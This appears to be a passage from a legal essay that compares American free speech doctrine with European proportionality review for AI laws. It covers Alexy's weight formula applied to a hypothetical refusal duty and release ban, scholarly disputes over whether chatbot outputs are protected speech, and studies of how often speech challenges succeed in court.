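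Hans's second example is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), about a law that required TikTok to cut ties with its Chinese parent company or shut down in the United States. The government said the law was meant to stop China from manipulating what Americans saw and from collecting their data. Kagan remarked at the hearing that the first reason sounded content-based, but the Court upheld the law on the second. Hans concludes that judges can now choose which of a government's motives to examine. He wants the Court to adopt balancing openly, and notes that Breyer wrote two recent majority opinions that depended on context, one on students' speech outside school and one on a flagpole at Boston's city hall.

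His examples show that judges can get around rules, but not that a balancing test would restrain judges any better. A judge who can choose between two motives can also choose how much weight to give each. Hans accepts that clear rules may reduce the chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech for fear of liability, but thinks current doctrine has become too convoluted to do so. Valeska reports that federal courts increasingly apply intermediate scrutiny as proportionality review.

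### The international standard applied to AI

In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, Evelyn Aswad (2026), a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, applies the global standard to chatbots. She starts from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of any kind. She argues that people exercise this right when they ask an AI model for information and when they share its answer as part of their own speech. A court can therefore protect AI outputs without deciding whether a machine can speak.

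Barthold reaches a similar starting point through American listener rights, but his argument leads to strict scrutiny for laws that control what models say, while Aswad's leads to the Covenant's test of legality, legitimacy and necessity. Under the Covenant's test, which is meant to be demanding, a user who wanted an answer could challenge the example statute's refusal duty. The government would then have to show that the law defined the forbidden instructions clearly, served an aim the Covenant lists and went no further than necessary. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) adds, in an opinion on language models, that governments must not use such limits to "suppress dissent or censor legitimate speech".

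Aswad also thinks that companies offering general-purpose AI should respect freedom of expression, because under international standards on business, companies should respect human rights. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt has turned the same test into criteria for judging how AI companies' usage policies treat disinformation. Neither proposal gives an American user a legal claim, because the Covenant is not directly enforceable in US courts.

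The Council of Europe has worked out in more detail what proportionate AI safeguards might involve. A steering committee adopted the *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) in December 2025, and it then went to member governments' representatives. The note divides an AI system into three layers. Developers train a base model at the foundation layer, turn it into an assistant and add filters at the tool layer, and build it into an app or other service at the product layer. The refusal duty mostly concerns the tool layer.

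The Council of Europe recommends that governments and developers assess each safeguard before deployment to check whether it could restrict more expression than intended. It also wants developers to keep a record that auditors can check, including the justification for each safeguard. It warns that automated filters without human oversight can misclassify parody, satire and other speech that depends on context, and that too little moderation can also harm expression.

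For the refusal duty, this advice would mean testing whether a filter that blocks nerve agent recipes also blocks questions from a chemistry student or a doctor treating poisoning. Such a test would give a court better evidence than a general promise that the filter is narrow, but a court need not follow the note.

### Alexy's weight formula

The balancing step is the hardest to make transparent, because a judge can write that one interest "outweighs" another without explaining how. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, objected that courts have no rational standard for such weighing. Robert Alexy tried to meet the objection with a formula in the 2002 English edition of *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* and in later essays. In a free speech case, it can be written like this:

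W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line is about expression. I₁ is how seriously the law interferes with expression, A₁ is the abstract weight of expression, meaning its importance apart from the facts of the case, and R₁ is how reliable the evidence of interference is. The bottom line repeats the three scores for the interest the law protects, so I₂ is how seriously that interest would suffer without the law. Alexy scores interference and abstract weight as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). He scores reliability as 1 if the factual claims are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are not evidently false. The law is disproportionate if W is above 1 and survives review if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature.

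Alexy illustrated the scoring with a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded the officer 12,000 marks. On Alexy's reading, the Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with expression (4). It judged the harm from "born murderer" to be moderate at most (2), because the magazine gave joke descriptions to many people. W was therefore at least 2, and the magazine won on that point. The court judged the harm from "cripple" to be serious (4), which produced a tie, and it allowed damages for that word.

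We can apply the formula to two clauses of the example statute, using invented scores. Suppose that expression and public safety have the same abstract weight (4), that both clauses certainly interfere with expression (1), and that the harm they aim to prevent is serious (4). The refusal duty interferes lightly (1), because users can still ask about everything else. The release ban interferes moderately (2), because outside researchers lose access to the weights but the developer can still offer the model through its own service.

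If the evidence that each clause would prevent the harm is plausible (½), the refusal duty scores (1 × 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × ½) = 0.5, and the release ban scores (2 × 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × ½) = 1. The table shows how these scores change when only the reliability of that evidence changes.

| Evidence that the clause prevents the harm | Refusal duty | Release ban |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (1) | 0.25, upheld | 0.5, upheld |
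| Plausible (½) | 0.5, upheld | 1, tie |
| Not evidently false (¼) | 1, tie | 2, struck down |

The release ban can therefore pass, tie or fail depending on how certain the evidence is, even if the ban and the danger stay the same. This result reflects Alexy's rule that the more a law interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. The refusal duty survives at every level of evidence, but with the weakest evidence it survives only because the legislature wins ties. If the filters blocked many lawful questions, a judge might call the interference moderate, and the refusal duty would then score the same as the release ban. If a judge called the release ban a serious interference, even certain evidence would produce only a tie.

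Alexy's three-step scale also limits the danger that defenders of categories see in *Dennis*, where a grave enough evil could outweigh speech however remote the evil was. A harm can score no higher than 4, whether it would kill a thousand people or a million, and weak evidence can offset that score. But Alexy also allows a finer scale with nine steps, from 1 to 256. If a judge used it for the gravity of the harm but kept the three-step scale for reliability, the danger would return, because weak evidence could no longer offset the highest scores for harm.

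### Whether expression and safety can be weighed at all

The formula requires a judge to compare values that may have no common measure, a problem philosophers call incommensurability. Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Tsesis cites an earlier American critic, the lawyer Laurent Frantz, who complained in 1963 that balancing meant "measuring the unmeasurable".

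Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional scholar, developed the objection in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). He argued that talk of weights makes a moral decision look like a neutral measurement and lets judges consider interests that should not count against a right at all. He criticized, for example, *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted Austria's seizure of a film that mocked Christian beliefs after weighing the offence to Catholics against the film-makers' freedom. He argued that the judges should first have asked whether people have any right to be spared that kind of offence.

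Kai Möller, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, replied that balancing can mean moral reasoning about which claim is stronger in the circumstances, rather than adding up quantities. A judge who reasons this way can refuse to count an illegitimate interest. But Francisco Urbina, a Chilean legal philosopher, argues in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) that proportionality fails if it compares quantities, because the values have no common unit, and that it gives judges almost no legal guidance if it is open-ended moral reasoning.

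Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a Brazilian constitutional scholar, answers the first half of Urbina's dilemma by arguing that people can often compare two things without measuring them in a shared unit, especially when the choice is between a small loss of one value and a large loss of another. Almost anyone would accept a slightly less helpful chatbot to prevent a mass poisoning. The comparison is harder when the losses are closer in size, as they may be with the release ban, where researchers lose something important and the danger is disputed.

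The formula does not remove this difficulty. Alexy's numbers record judgements someone has already made, and a judge who dislikes the release ban can reach the desired result by calling the interference serious. But critics can use the scores to see where they disagree. A researcher could challenge the score for interference, or a biosecurity expert the score for reliability, without arguing about the whole decision at once.

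Supporters also reply that many cases end before the balancing step, because the law is too vague or a narrower one would work as well. Courts can reach either finding without a common measure for speech and safety. Supporters add that the categorical approach depends on comparisons between values too, since someone had to decide that preventing fraud was worth restricting speech. Defenders of categories can accept this and still prefer a comparison made once, in calmer times, to one that judges repeat in every case.

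### Whether balancing favours the state

Some American critics expect balancing to favour the government, whatever its theory. The lawyer Floyd Abrams, whom Tsesis quotes, thinks Breyer's interpretations resemble those of European countries with "more limited free speech protections". Vikram Amar and Alan Brownstein call Breyer's method a "free-form balancing approach". Breyer wrote in *Sorrell* that judges should "defer significantly" to legitimate commercial regulation, and AI companies could expect a government to quote that line against them.

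Tsesis answers that courts need not improvise when they balance interests. They can ask whether a law serves a traditional function of government, such as protecting health or preventing fraud, or tries to control opinion. He concedes that Breyer left no definite guidance on which considerations should weigh more heavily. Tsesis's own distinction may not help much with AI, because a law that stops models from giving dangerous medical advice protects health but also controls what millions of people can read about medicine.

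The results elsewhere are mixed. The Canadian court that rejected the tobacco advertising ban had also, in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), upheld the law that prosecutors used to charge a teacher with promoting hatred of Jews to his pupils. American law would almost certainly protect that speech from criminal punishment. Both Canadian decisions used the same test, so the method alone does not determine how much a court defers to the state. Indian rulings on online speech offer further evidence of how far judges will trust the state. Defenders of categorical rules would add that this uncertainty itself weakens protection for speech.

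Alexy's rule for ties also helps the government. The legislature wins in five of the table's six results, and two of those are ties. A court could instead decide ties for the speaker, at least where a law restricts political or scientific speech. With the scores used here, the release ban would then fail when the evidence was only plausible, and the refusal duty would fail when the evidence was at its weakest.

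## The view that AI outputs are not protected speech

Both methods of review start once a judge accepts that a law restricts expression. Several American scholars think most laws about AI outputs don't restrict expression, because nobody is speaking when a model produces text. Lawyers call this a dispute about coverage, meaning whether free speech law applies to something, as distinct from how strongly the law protects it. If AI outputs lack coverage, the example statute's output control and refusal duty would face little review under either method. The disclosure duty would still raise a free speech question, because it makes the company itself speak.

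### Salib's search for a speaker

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, begins by arguing that effective safety laws must test what models produce and penalise dangerous outputs before they cause large-scale harm. Developers train a language model on text, and nobody can interpret the resulting weights, whereas the programmers of the video game Pong chose the ball's speed and wrote it into the code. A language model also answers questions on subjects its developers know nothing about. Developers therefore can't specify its answers or predict them in detail, and a regulator can't judge its safety by reading the code.

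If outputs were protected speech, such laws would have to pass strict scrutiny or the *Brandenburg* test, which requires imminent harm. Salib accepts that some narrow laws might survive, but he thinks a law narrowed to satisfy the courts would protect the public much less than one designed to be effective.

Salib then considers who might be speaking. A game designer can tell a personal story through software, but a chatbot's developer wants it to be able to say almost anything, including things the developer would reject. He compares the developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's speech. Users are not speaking either, since they ask questions to get answers they don't already have. The model has no constitutional rights, because the First Amendment currently protects only humans within US jurisdiction. Under *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a company has speech rights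 only because people speak through it, so it can't claim rights in words that no person spoke.

The comparison with a parent is least convincing for refusals. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. Salib says this gives the model only general guidance, as a parent does when teaching a child good values. But a developer that trains a model to decline requests for nerve agent recipes has decided in advance how the model should respond to them. The refusal duty regulates that decision, so a developer has a better claim to be speaking through those refusals than through the model's answers about gardening or tax.

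Salib would still give AI outputs some protection. He suggests that courts could treat them as the words of a speaker who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans want to hear. A law restricting the outputs would then need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest. Alternatively, courts could treat AI models as tools for producing speech, like loudspeakers, and apply intermediate scrutiny. He expects rules against deadly outputs to survive most easily, rules against deceptive outputs to need more careful drafting, and rules against bigoted outputs to have the most trouble.

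### Knowing and intending what one says

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a more exact test in *Speech Certainty* (2025), a *Stanford Law Review* article. They argue that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. When the First Amendment was written, people communicated by speaking, writing or printing, and they knew their own words in each case. A programmer who writes a rule to delete every post containing a certain word also knows what the rule will do. The developer of a chatbot doesn't know what it will tell a particular user, so its answers fail the test.

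Barthold's examples of Jackson Pollock's paint drops and the editor's coin toss don't clearly defeat this test, because Pollock saw each painting before he exhibited it and the editor knows which article won before the paper goes to press. John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4* (1951) is a harder case. Its performers turn the dials of twelve radios, which play whatever is on the air. Cage could not have known what the audience would hear at any performance, yet an American court would surely protect the piece. Austin and Levy could answer that Cage's expression lay in the arrangement, but a developer could make the same claim about the design of a chatbot.

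Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, accept the certainty test and add that a speaker must be human and must intend to communicate. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court protected pupils who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War, but a clothing factory that throws away scraps of the same cloth expresses nothing. Producing words is not enough either. In *Miles v. City Council* (1983), a federal appeals court declined to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a cat whose owners collected money from people who heard him talk. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison also observe that AI companies disown their models' answers. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent the company's views.

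They limit their claim to general-purpose models, and accept that a developer who directed a model towards a particular message might be speaking through it. Some of their evidence is about what AI can do, such as the claim that it can't make significant innovations. Newer models have weakened that evidence, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it, because a more capable AI still wouldn't be human.

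Atkinson and colleagues distinguish between generating an output and using it. In their view, a person who publishes a chatbot's essay is communicating intentionally, so a ban on publishing it would restrict speech, but a ban on generating it would not. This could let a government suppress the essay before anyone could publish it, so they would have courts ask whether a law stifles speech that people would predictably go on to produce. They favour a weak form of intermediate scrutiny over rational basis review, which a government can almost always satisfy.

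### Developers and users as speakers

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, reach the opposite conclusion, partly by arguing that developers and users speak through AI. A developer chooses what to train a model on and which answers to encourage, much as a newspaper publisher hires reporters and sets policies without writing the articles. They admit that this argument may protect too much, because companies make many decisions that affect what they later say, and protecting all of them would be absurd. They also discuss the law professor Dan Burk's comparison of AI outputs to patterns in clouds, which people find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. They reply that AI outputs differ because developers design models to produce things people will understand.

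The comparison between AI companies and newspapers is imperfect because reporters have speech rights of their own. Salib could argue that a publisher's rights build on its reporters' rights, and that an AI company has no equivalent rights to build on.

Users have a more straightforward claim, because they use AI to draft letters, edit articles and research what they want to say. Volokh and his co-authors compare this to filming the police in public, which several federal appeals courts protect because a recording helps people speak later. Atkinson and colleagues reply that people who film know where they are pointing the camera, whereas nobody expected Google's search AI to recommend putting glue on pizza. They add that a sculptor has no free speech right to carve marble with a machine gun. But legislatures restrict machine guns because they kill people, not because of what sculptors might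 make with them. A law that restricts an AI model because of what people might write with it is harder to justify in that way.

### Whether listeners have rights when nobody speaks

Volokh and colleagues consider the rights of listeners their strongest argument. The leading case is *Lamont*, the challenge to the Post Office's rule on foreign communist propaganda. The magazine at issue, the *Peking Review*, came from a foreign government, and it was doubtful that the sender had any First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court therefore relied on the rights of the addressee, Corliss Lamont. Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that without such rights there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

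Later cases extended the principle. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court cited the right to receive information when it barred states from punishing people for keeping obscene films at home. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), consumers rather than pharmacists challenged a ban on advertising drug prices, and won. Volokh and his co-authors add that although American courts have said the dead have no constitutional rights, a government that banned Aristotle's works would violate the rights of his readers.

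These examples show that listeners can have rights even if the speaker has none, but not that they have rights when there is no speaker. The *Peking Review* and Aristotle's works both came from people who meant to communicate something. The *Virginia Pharmacy* opinion even states that "Freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker." Atkinson and colleagues argue that a city can remove a rock from a park without violating anyone's right to receive a message, even if a visitor finds a profound one in its shape.

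Volokh and his co-authors answer that listener rights rest on a communication's value to the listener, regardless of who or what produced it. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, quotes a similar argument from the law professor Margot Kaminski, who says that censoring a political novel written by an algorithm is as troubling for the reader as censoring one by Tolstoy. Bassini thinks the best reason to protect AI outputs is suspicion of government, which applies whether a person or a machine produced the words.

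Suppose visitors in the rock example began to see the rock as a symbol of the mayor's corruption, and the mayor removed it for that reason. A court could object because the mayor was trying to suppress an opinion, even though the rock expressed nothing. The same reasoning would count against a law that stopped chatbots from criticising the government. It is less useful for judging a law against weapon instructions, where the government fears that someone will follow them. Kaminski and two co-authors, whom Bassini also cites, acknowledge that courts need more than suspicion of government to decide when regulation is acceptable.

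Even if users have a right to receive AI outputs, it may be a weak one. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) concerned Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist whom American academics had invited to speak. The government refused him a visa, saying he had broken the conditions of an earlier visit. The Supreme Court accepted that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason". Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, cites the case to show that listeners can demand a justification when the speaker has no rights. Salib's more lenient test uses almost the same words as the Court did.

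But *Mandel* concerned immigration, over which Congress has exceptionally broad power. *Lamont* concerned mail already in the United States, and the Court struck the law down. A chatbot's answer to an American user resembles the magazine in *Lamont* more than the visa application in *Mandel*. If courts followed *Lamont*, the government would need a stronger justification for the refusal duty than Salib's listener test requires.

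A more recent obstacle is *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove other people's posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue as listeners without a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". Someone who asks a chatbot a question has a more direct connection to the answer than a member of the public has to a stranger's deleted post, but a court would still have to decide whether the answer had a speaker.

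### What philosophers add about listeners

Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that language models can't make assertions. People who assert something risk losing credibility, which is bad for them. A model that gives false answers may lose its users' trust, but that isn't bad for the model. If models have no interests, Brown reasons, any speech rights we gave them would really protect people, so the debate returns to the rights of users and developers.

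The case for users draws on another philosopher, Rubén Marciel, who argues that citizens have an interest in being well informed and in having well-informed fellow citizens. Brown shows that these interests can support opposite policies. A government might leave chatbots alone so that people can find the information they want, or it might make chatbots present several sides of a controversy and block conspiracy theories. *Lamont* supports only the first policy, since it gave listeners a right against government interference. Anyone who wants to protect AI outputs because they inform voters needs another reason to reject the second.

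Marciel's two interests carry little weight for the refusal duty, because a recipe for a nerve agent doesn't help anyone decide how to vote. A proportionality court could consider that when weighing the loss to users, but American courts could not deny the recipe protection just because they thought it worthless, since *Stevens* rejected that method.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and later rulings

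In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the *Garcia* lawsuit. Her decision was the first prominent American ruling on these questions, and it left most of them open. The defendants had relied partly on users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the outputs were speech.

Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' First Amendment rights. She also allowed product liability claims to proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She did not rule that AI outputs can never be speech, choose a level of scrutiny or find that the chatbot had caused the teenager's death. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed this one because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

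Rulings about social media feeds offer some guidance. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. That hurt TikTok, because federal law shields platforms from liability for other people's posts but not for their own speech. A few months after Conway's ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the federal appeals court for California and other western states was more cautious, saying that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. Neither case settles the status of model-generated text, since a feed mostly ranks posts that people wrote.

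The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI outputs are protected speech. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, including most political falsehoods and sexual images made without consent. Mei regrets this and wants courts to rebuild the doctrine so that legislatures can respond. This makes Mei's conclusion more credible, because Mei would have good reason to welcome Salib's argument if it described current law.

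### Coverage under Article 10

European law can cover AI outputs more easily than American law can. Bassini points out that the First Amendment forbids laws abridging speech without saying whose, while Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives freedom of expression to "everyone". The word "everyone" makes it harder to give rights to a machine. But Article 10 also expressly protects the freedom to receive information, which American courts had to infer. Bassini therefore sees no apparent reason to exclude AI outputs, although he stresses that a court can find an output covered and still let the state restrict it.

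European courts have said little about words that machines produce. The closest cases concern Google's autocomplete. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a complaint from a businessman whose name Google had completed with "Scientology" and "fraud". The court found that the suggestions conveyed meaning and were Google's own content, but did not decide whether freedom of expression covered them.

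Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as media technology*, focus on the technology, so they don't need to identify a speaker. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that Article 10 protects the means of communication as well as the content. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), it ruled for an electronics company that Swiss authorities had stopped from receiving Soviet television by satellite dish. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), it found a violation after Turkey blocked all of Google Sites to block one page.

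Bouché and his co-authors apply these cases to journalists, who already use language models to draft stories and answer readers' questions. A state that restricted this use would have to justify the restriction under Article 10(2). It could not do so just by showing that journalists managed without AI, because the court judges new technologies by their current role in public debate. Bouché and his co-authors think the press deserves stronger protection than other users. But neither *Autronic* nor *Yıldırım* involved a news organisation, so an ordinary chatbot user could rely on them too.

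### Why coverage matters more in the United States

The table applies each view to the refusal duty.

| View of AI outputs | Test for the refusal duty | Likely focus of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Users and listeners have full First Amendment rights (Volokh and colleagues) | Strict scrutiny, if the duty is content-based | Whether a less restrictive measure would work |
| AI is a tool for producing speech (Salib) | Intermediate scrutiny | Whether the duty blocks substantially more speech than necessary |
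| Outputs are not speech, but restricting them may affect later speech (Atkinson and colleagues) | Weak intermediate scrutiny | Whether users would predictably lose the chance to say something |
| Outputs are the words of a speaker without rights (Salib) | A legitimate and bona fide interest | Whether the government's stated reason is genuine |
| Article 10 covers outputs (Bassini) | Proportionality review | How much refusals achieve, and which lawful answers users lose |

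If a US court decides that the First Amendment covers chatbot outputs, the government may have to defend the refusal duty under strict scrutiny, which almost no speech law has survived. If the court decides otherwise, the duty will almost certainly stand. Both sides therefore have good reason to spend most of their effort arguing over coverage, even though settling that question doesn't help a judge assess how dangerous a chatbot's answers are or how many harmless answers a filter would block.

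A European government has less to gain from denying that free expression covers AI outputs. It can accept that the refusal duty restricts expression, then argue that preventing mass deaths justifies withholding a few recipes. Users can still challenge a badly designed filter, but how much this protects them depends on how closely the court examines the state's reasons. A court that allows a wide margin of appreciation might protect users little more than Salib's weakest test would.

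A court's mistake is also riskier in the American dispute. A useful safety law may fail if the court wrongly grants full protection, but if it wrongly denies any coverage, a government could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticise officials, and users might have no effective challenge. Salib's tool category and the test that Atkinson and colleagues propose are meant to avoid these outcomes. Both lead to some form of intermediate scrutiny, the American test that Breyer equated with proportionality.

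## The view that American courts already balance

Some scholars think the contrast between the two methods is overstated, because American judges already ask most of the questions a proportionality court would. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, G.S. Hans drew that conclusion from a few Supreme Court decisions. Tyler Valeska, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, collected 434 decisions from 2006 to 2025 in which federal appeals courts applied intermediate scrutiny to a First Amendment claim, and found that challengers won 40 percent of them. In *The Test That Ate Everything* (2007), Ashutosh Bhagwat had found a rate of about 27 percent for 1983 to 2005.

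### How intermediate scrutiny became stricter

Valeska thinks the Supreme Court has changed its approach twice. In *Schneider v. State* (1939), it struck down city bans on handing out leaflets in the street. The cities wanted clean streets, and the Court told them to punish litterers instead. Review became much weaker after *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld a ban on destroying draft cards and dismissed the alternatives in a single sentence. In *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), it let the Park Service stop demonstrators from sleeping in a park opposite the White House, although they were sleeping there to draw attention to homelessness.

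The Court began to demand evidence again in the 1990s. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), it struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from abortion clinics, because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures such as prosecuting harassment or seeking injunctions against particular protesters.

Lower courts have followed. Oklahoma City barred pedestrians from standing on many road medians, which stopped people from holding up signs or asking drivers for money there. The city said the rule was for safety, but in *McCraw v. City of Oklahoma City* (2020), a federal appeals court noted that it could not point to a single accident involving a pedestrian on a median. The judges asked why the city had not limited the ban to the most dangerous medians or the busiest hours. They also rejected the argument that people could use the sidewalk instead, because drivers were less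 likely to see them there. A German court would ask much the same questions to test suitability and necessity.

### What Valeska counted

Valeska searched a legal database for First Amendment decisions that mentioned intermediate scrutiny or used its standard wording, then followed citations to find others. He included any decision in which the court applied a test that worked as intermediate scrutiny, whatever the court called it. He left out cases that the court decided without reaching that test, for example because an advertisement was misleading and so unprotected.

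Valeska counted each case once and recorded a win for the challenger if the court granted any relief on an intermediate scrutiny claim. A company that challenged five sign rules and defeated one would therefore count as a winner. The data also include appeals over preliminary injunctions, where a court decides only who is likely to win. The Supreme Court later reversed at least one of the recorded wins, a 2006 decision in favour of a Tennessee school.

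| Type of case | Challengers' wins, 2006–2025 | Win rate | Bhagwat's rate, 1983–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial speech | 47 of 85 | 55% | 38.5% |
| Exacting scrutiny (political donations, compelled disclosure) | 8 of 17 | 47% | – |
| Speech by public employees | 27 of 59 | 46% | 50% |
| Content-neutral rules | 81 of 231 | 35% | 18.9% |
| Secondary effects | 10 of 42 | 24% | 35.3% |
| All cases | 173 of 434 | 40% | about 27% |

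Secondary-effects cases concern rules on strip clubs, adult bookshops and similar businesses. Governments defend these rules by pointing to crime and blight around the premises, and courts often accept studies from other cities as proof. Challengers in these cases now do worse than in Bhagwat's period. Most of the overall improvement in challengers' results comes from cases about commercial speech and content-neutral rules. Advertisers still win far more often than people who challenge content-neutral rules, such as limits on protests, and Valeska finds that hard to justify.

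A win rate depends on which disputes reach a court as well as on how judges decide them. Even if judges apply the test as strictly as before, challengers will lose more often if cities stop passing careless sign codes, and win more often if advocacy groups choose their cases more carefully. Valeska accepts that his data can't separate these causes from a change in the law.

The rate also fell within his period, from 43 percent in 2006–2015 to 36 percent in 2016–2025, though a gap of that size could be chance. Valeska suggests that governments may have responded to stricter review by gathering better evidence and drafting narrower laws. That is plausible, but if stricter review can first raise the win rate and then lower it, the win rate alone can't show how strict review is. The reasoning in opinions such as *McCraw* is better evidence. Valeska finds the same kind of reasoning in "a substantial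 share" of the decisions, but that finding is less precise than his count of wins.

### How often laws survive strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny is usually described as "strict in theory and fatal in fact", a phrase the legal scholar Gerald Gunther coined in 1972. In *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006), Adam Winkler tested that description against every strict scrutiny decision that federal trial courts, appeals courts and the Supreme Court published between 1990 and 2003. He found that 22 percent of speech restrictions survived, compared with 30 percent across all constitutional rights and 59 percent for burdens on religious liberty. Winkler concluded that strict scrutiny is "survivable in fact". Laws therefore survive the test more often in the lower courts than the Supreme Court's record suggests.

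Even so, classification matters a great deal. Governments won about 73 percent of the intermediate scrutiny appeals in Bhagwat's study, which covers all of Winkler's period. The two studies counted different courts and scored cases differently, and the laws that face strict scrutiny may be worse laws. But the gap between this rate and Winkler's rate for strict scrutiny is hard to reconcile with the idea that American judges balance interests whatever the official test is. Valeska's evidence supports the narrower claim that judges often balance interests once a law has qualified for intermediate scrutiny.

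Winkler (2009), in *Free Speech Federalism*, found that a law's survival also depended on which government had passed it. Over a 14-year period, federal courts applying strict scrutiny in free speech cases upheld 56 percent of federal laws, 24 percent of state laws and 3 percent of local laws.

States make most American AI law, including California's SB 53 and SB 243. If the old rates still applied, a content-based AI rule passed by Congress would have a better than even chance of surviving, but one passed by California would have only about a one in four chance. A city's chatbot rule would almost certainly be struck down.

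These rates are not reliable forecasts. Congress and city councils pass different kinds of laws, so some of the gap may reflect what the laws cover rather than who passed them. The cases also predate *Reed* (2015), which defined content-based laws broadly. In Winkler's first study, the survival rate across all rights fell from 40 percent in the early 1990s to 20 percent in the early 2000s. Still, a state might find it harder than Congress to persuade judges to defer to it on national security, one of the main reasons governments give for regulating frontier models.

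Valeska's figures for individual appeals courts are a rough guide to how often challengers win under intermediate scrutiny. Challengers won 39 percent of cases in both the circuit that includes California and the one that includes New York. They won 24 percent in the District of Columbia, where many challenges to federal agencies begin. But that court decided only 21 of the cases, and some were about the city's own rules.

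### *Paxton* and the choice of test

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision on age checks for pornographic websites, supports the view that American judges balance, although the Court did much of the balancing before it applied any test. The Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if a child saw the material. At least 21 other states had similar laws.

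Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the state's power to keep sexual material from children includes the ordinary means of exercising it, such as asking for proof of age. Adults therefore have no right to avoid the age check, though they have a right to see the material. He compared them to the protester in *O'Brien*, who was free to oppose the draft but had no right to destroy his draft card.

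Shops that sell pornographic magazines have long had to check customers' ages, and nobody had seriously challenged those rules. Thomas doubted that the rules would survive strict scrutiny, which he called "ill suited for such nuanced work". He thought only a less exacting standard could take proper account of both free speech and the state's interest in protecting children, so he was already comparing the two interests when he chose the test.

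The Volokh Conspiracy's *Big Free Speech Takeaway from Today's Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) presents the majority's statement that strict scrutiny is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances" as the main lesson of the case, even though the Court upheld the law. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion counted only one speech law that had survived strict scrutiny, the one in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). That count depends partly on how one treats *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which five justices upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign donations. Thomas left that case out because one of the five, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought strict scrutiny did not apply. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Paxton*, described the test as very demanding but not fatal.

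Clay Calvert (2025), discussing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, complains that the Court sometimes "invents workarounds" when the normal rules would produce a result the justices dislike. A government defending an AI law would have reason to try something similar by arguing that the law burdens protected speech only incidentally. But *Paxton* may not help it much, because the decision depends on material that a state may keep from children but not from adults, and instructions for making a nerve agent aren't in that category.

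After choosing intermediate scrutiny, the Court required little of Texas. The parties disagreed about whether "harmful to minors" meant harmful to a toddler or to a 17-year-old, and about whether a website had to check ages for all its pages or only the sexual ones. The Court left both questions open. Valeska objects that judges can't weigh a burden they haven't defined.

He also contrasts the Court's treatment of privacy in *Paxton* with *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). *Bonta* concerned a California rule requiring charities to reveal their major donors, and the Court took seriously the risk that leaks would frighten donors away. In *Paxton*, it treated the fear of leaks mostly as a fear of embarrassment, and reasoned that websites and age-checking companies had good commercial reasons to protect users' data.

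### Comparing success rates across systems

Comparing how often challenges to speech laws succeed in Strasbourg and in American courts would be useful, but the published totals can mislead. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR found violations of freedom of expression by Turkey in 432 rulings* counts the times the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had breached Article 10 between 2002 and 2025. The total excludes complaints that failed. If the court had ruled on 500 complaints, the success rate would be about 86 percent, but if it had ruled on 2,000, it would be about 22 percent.

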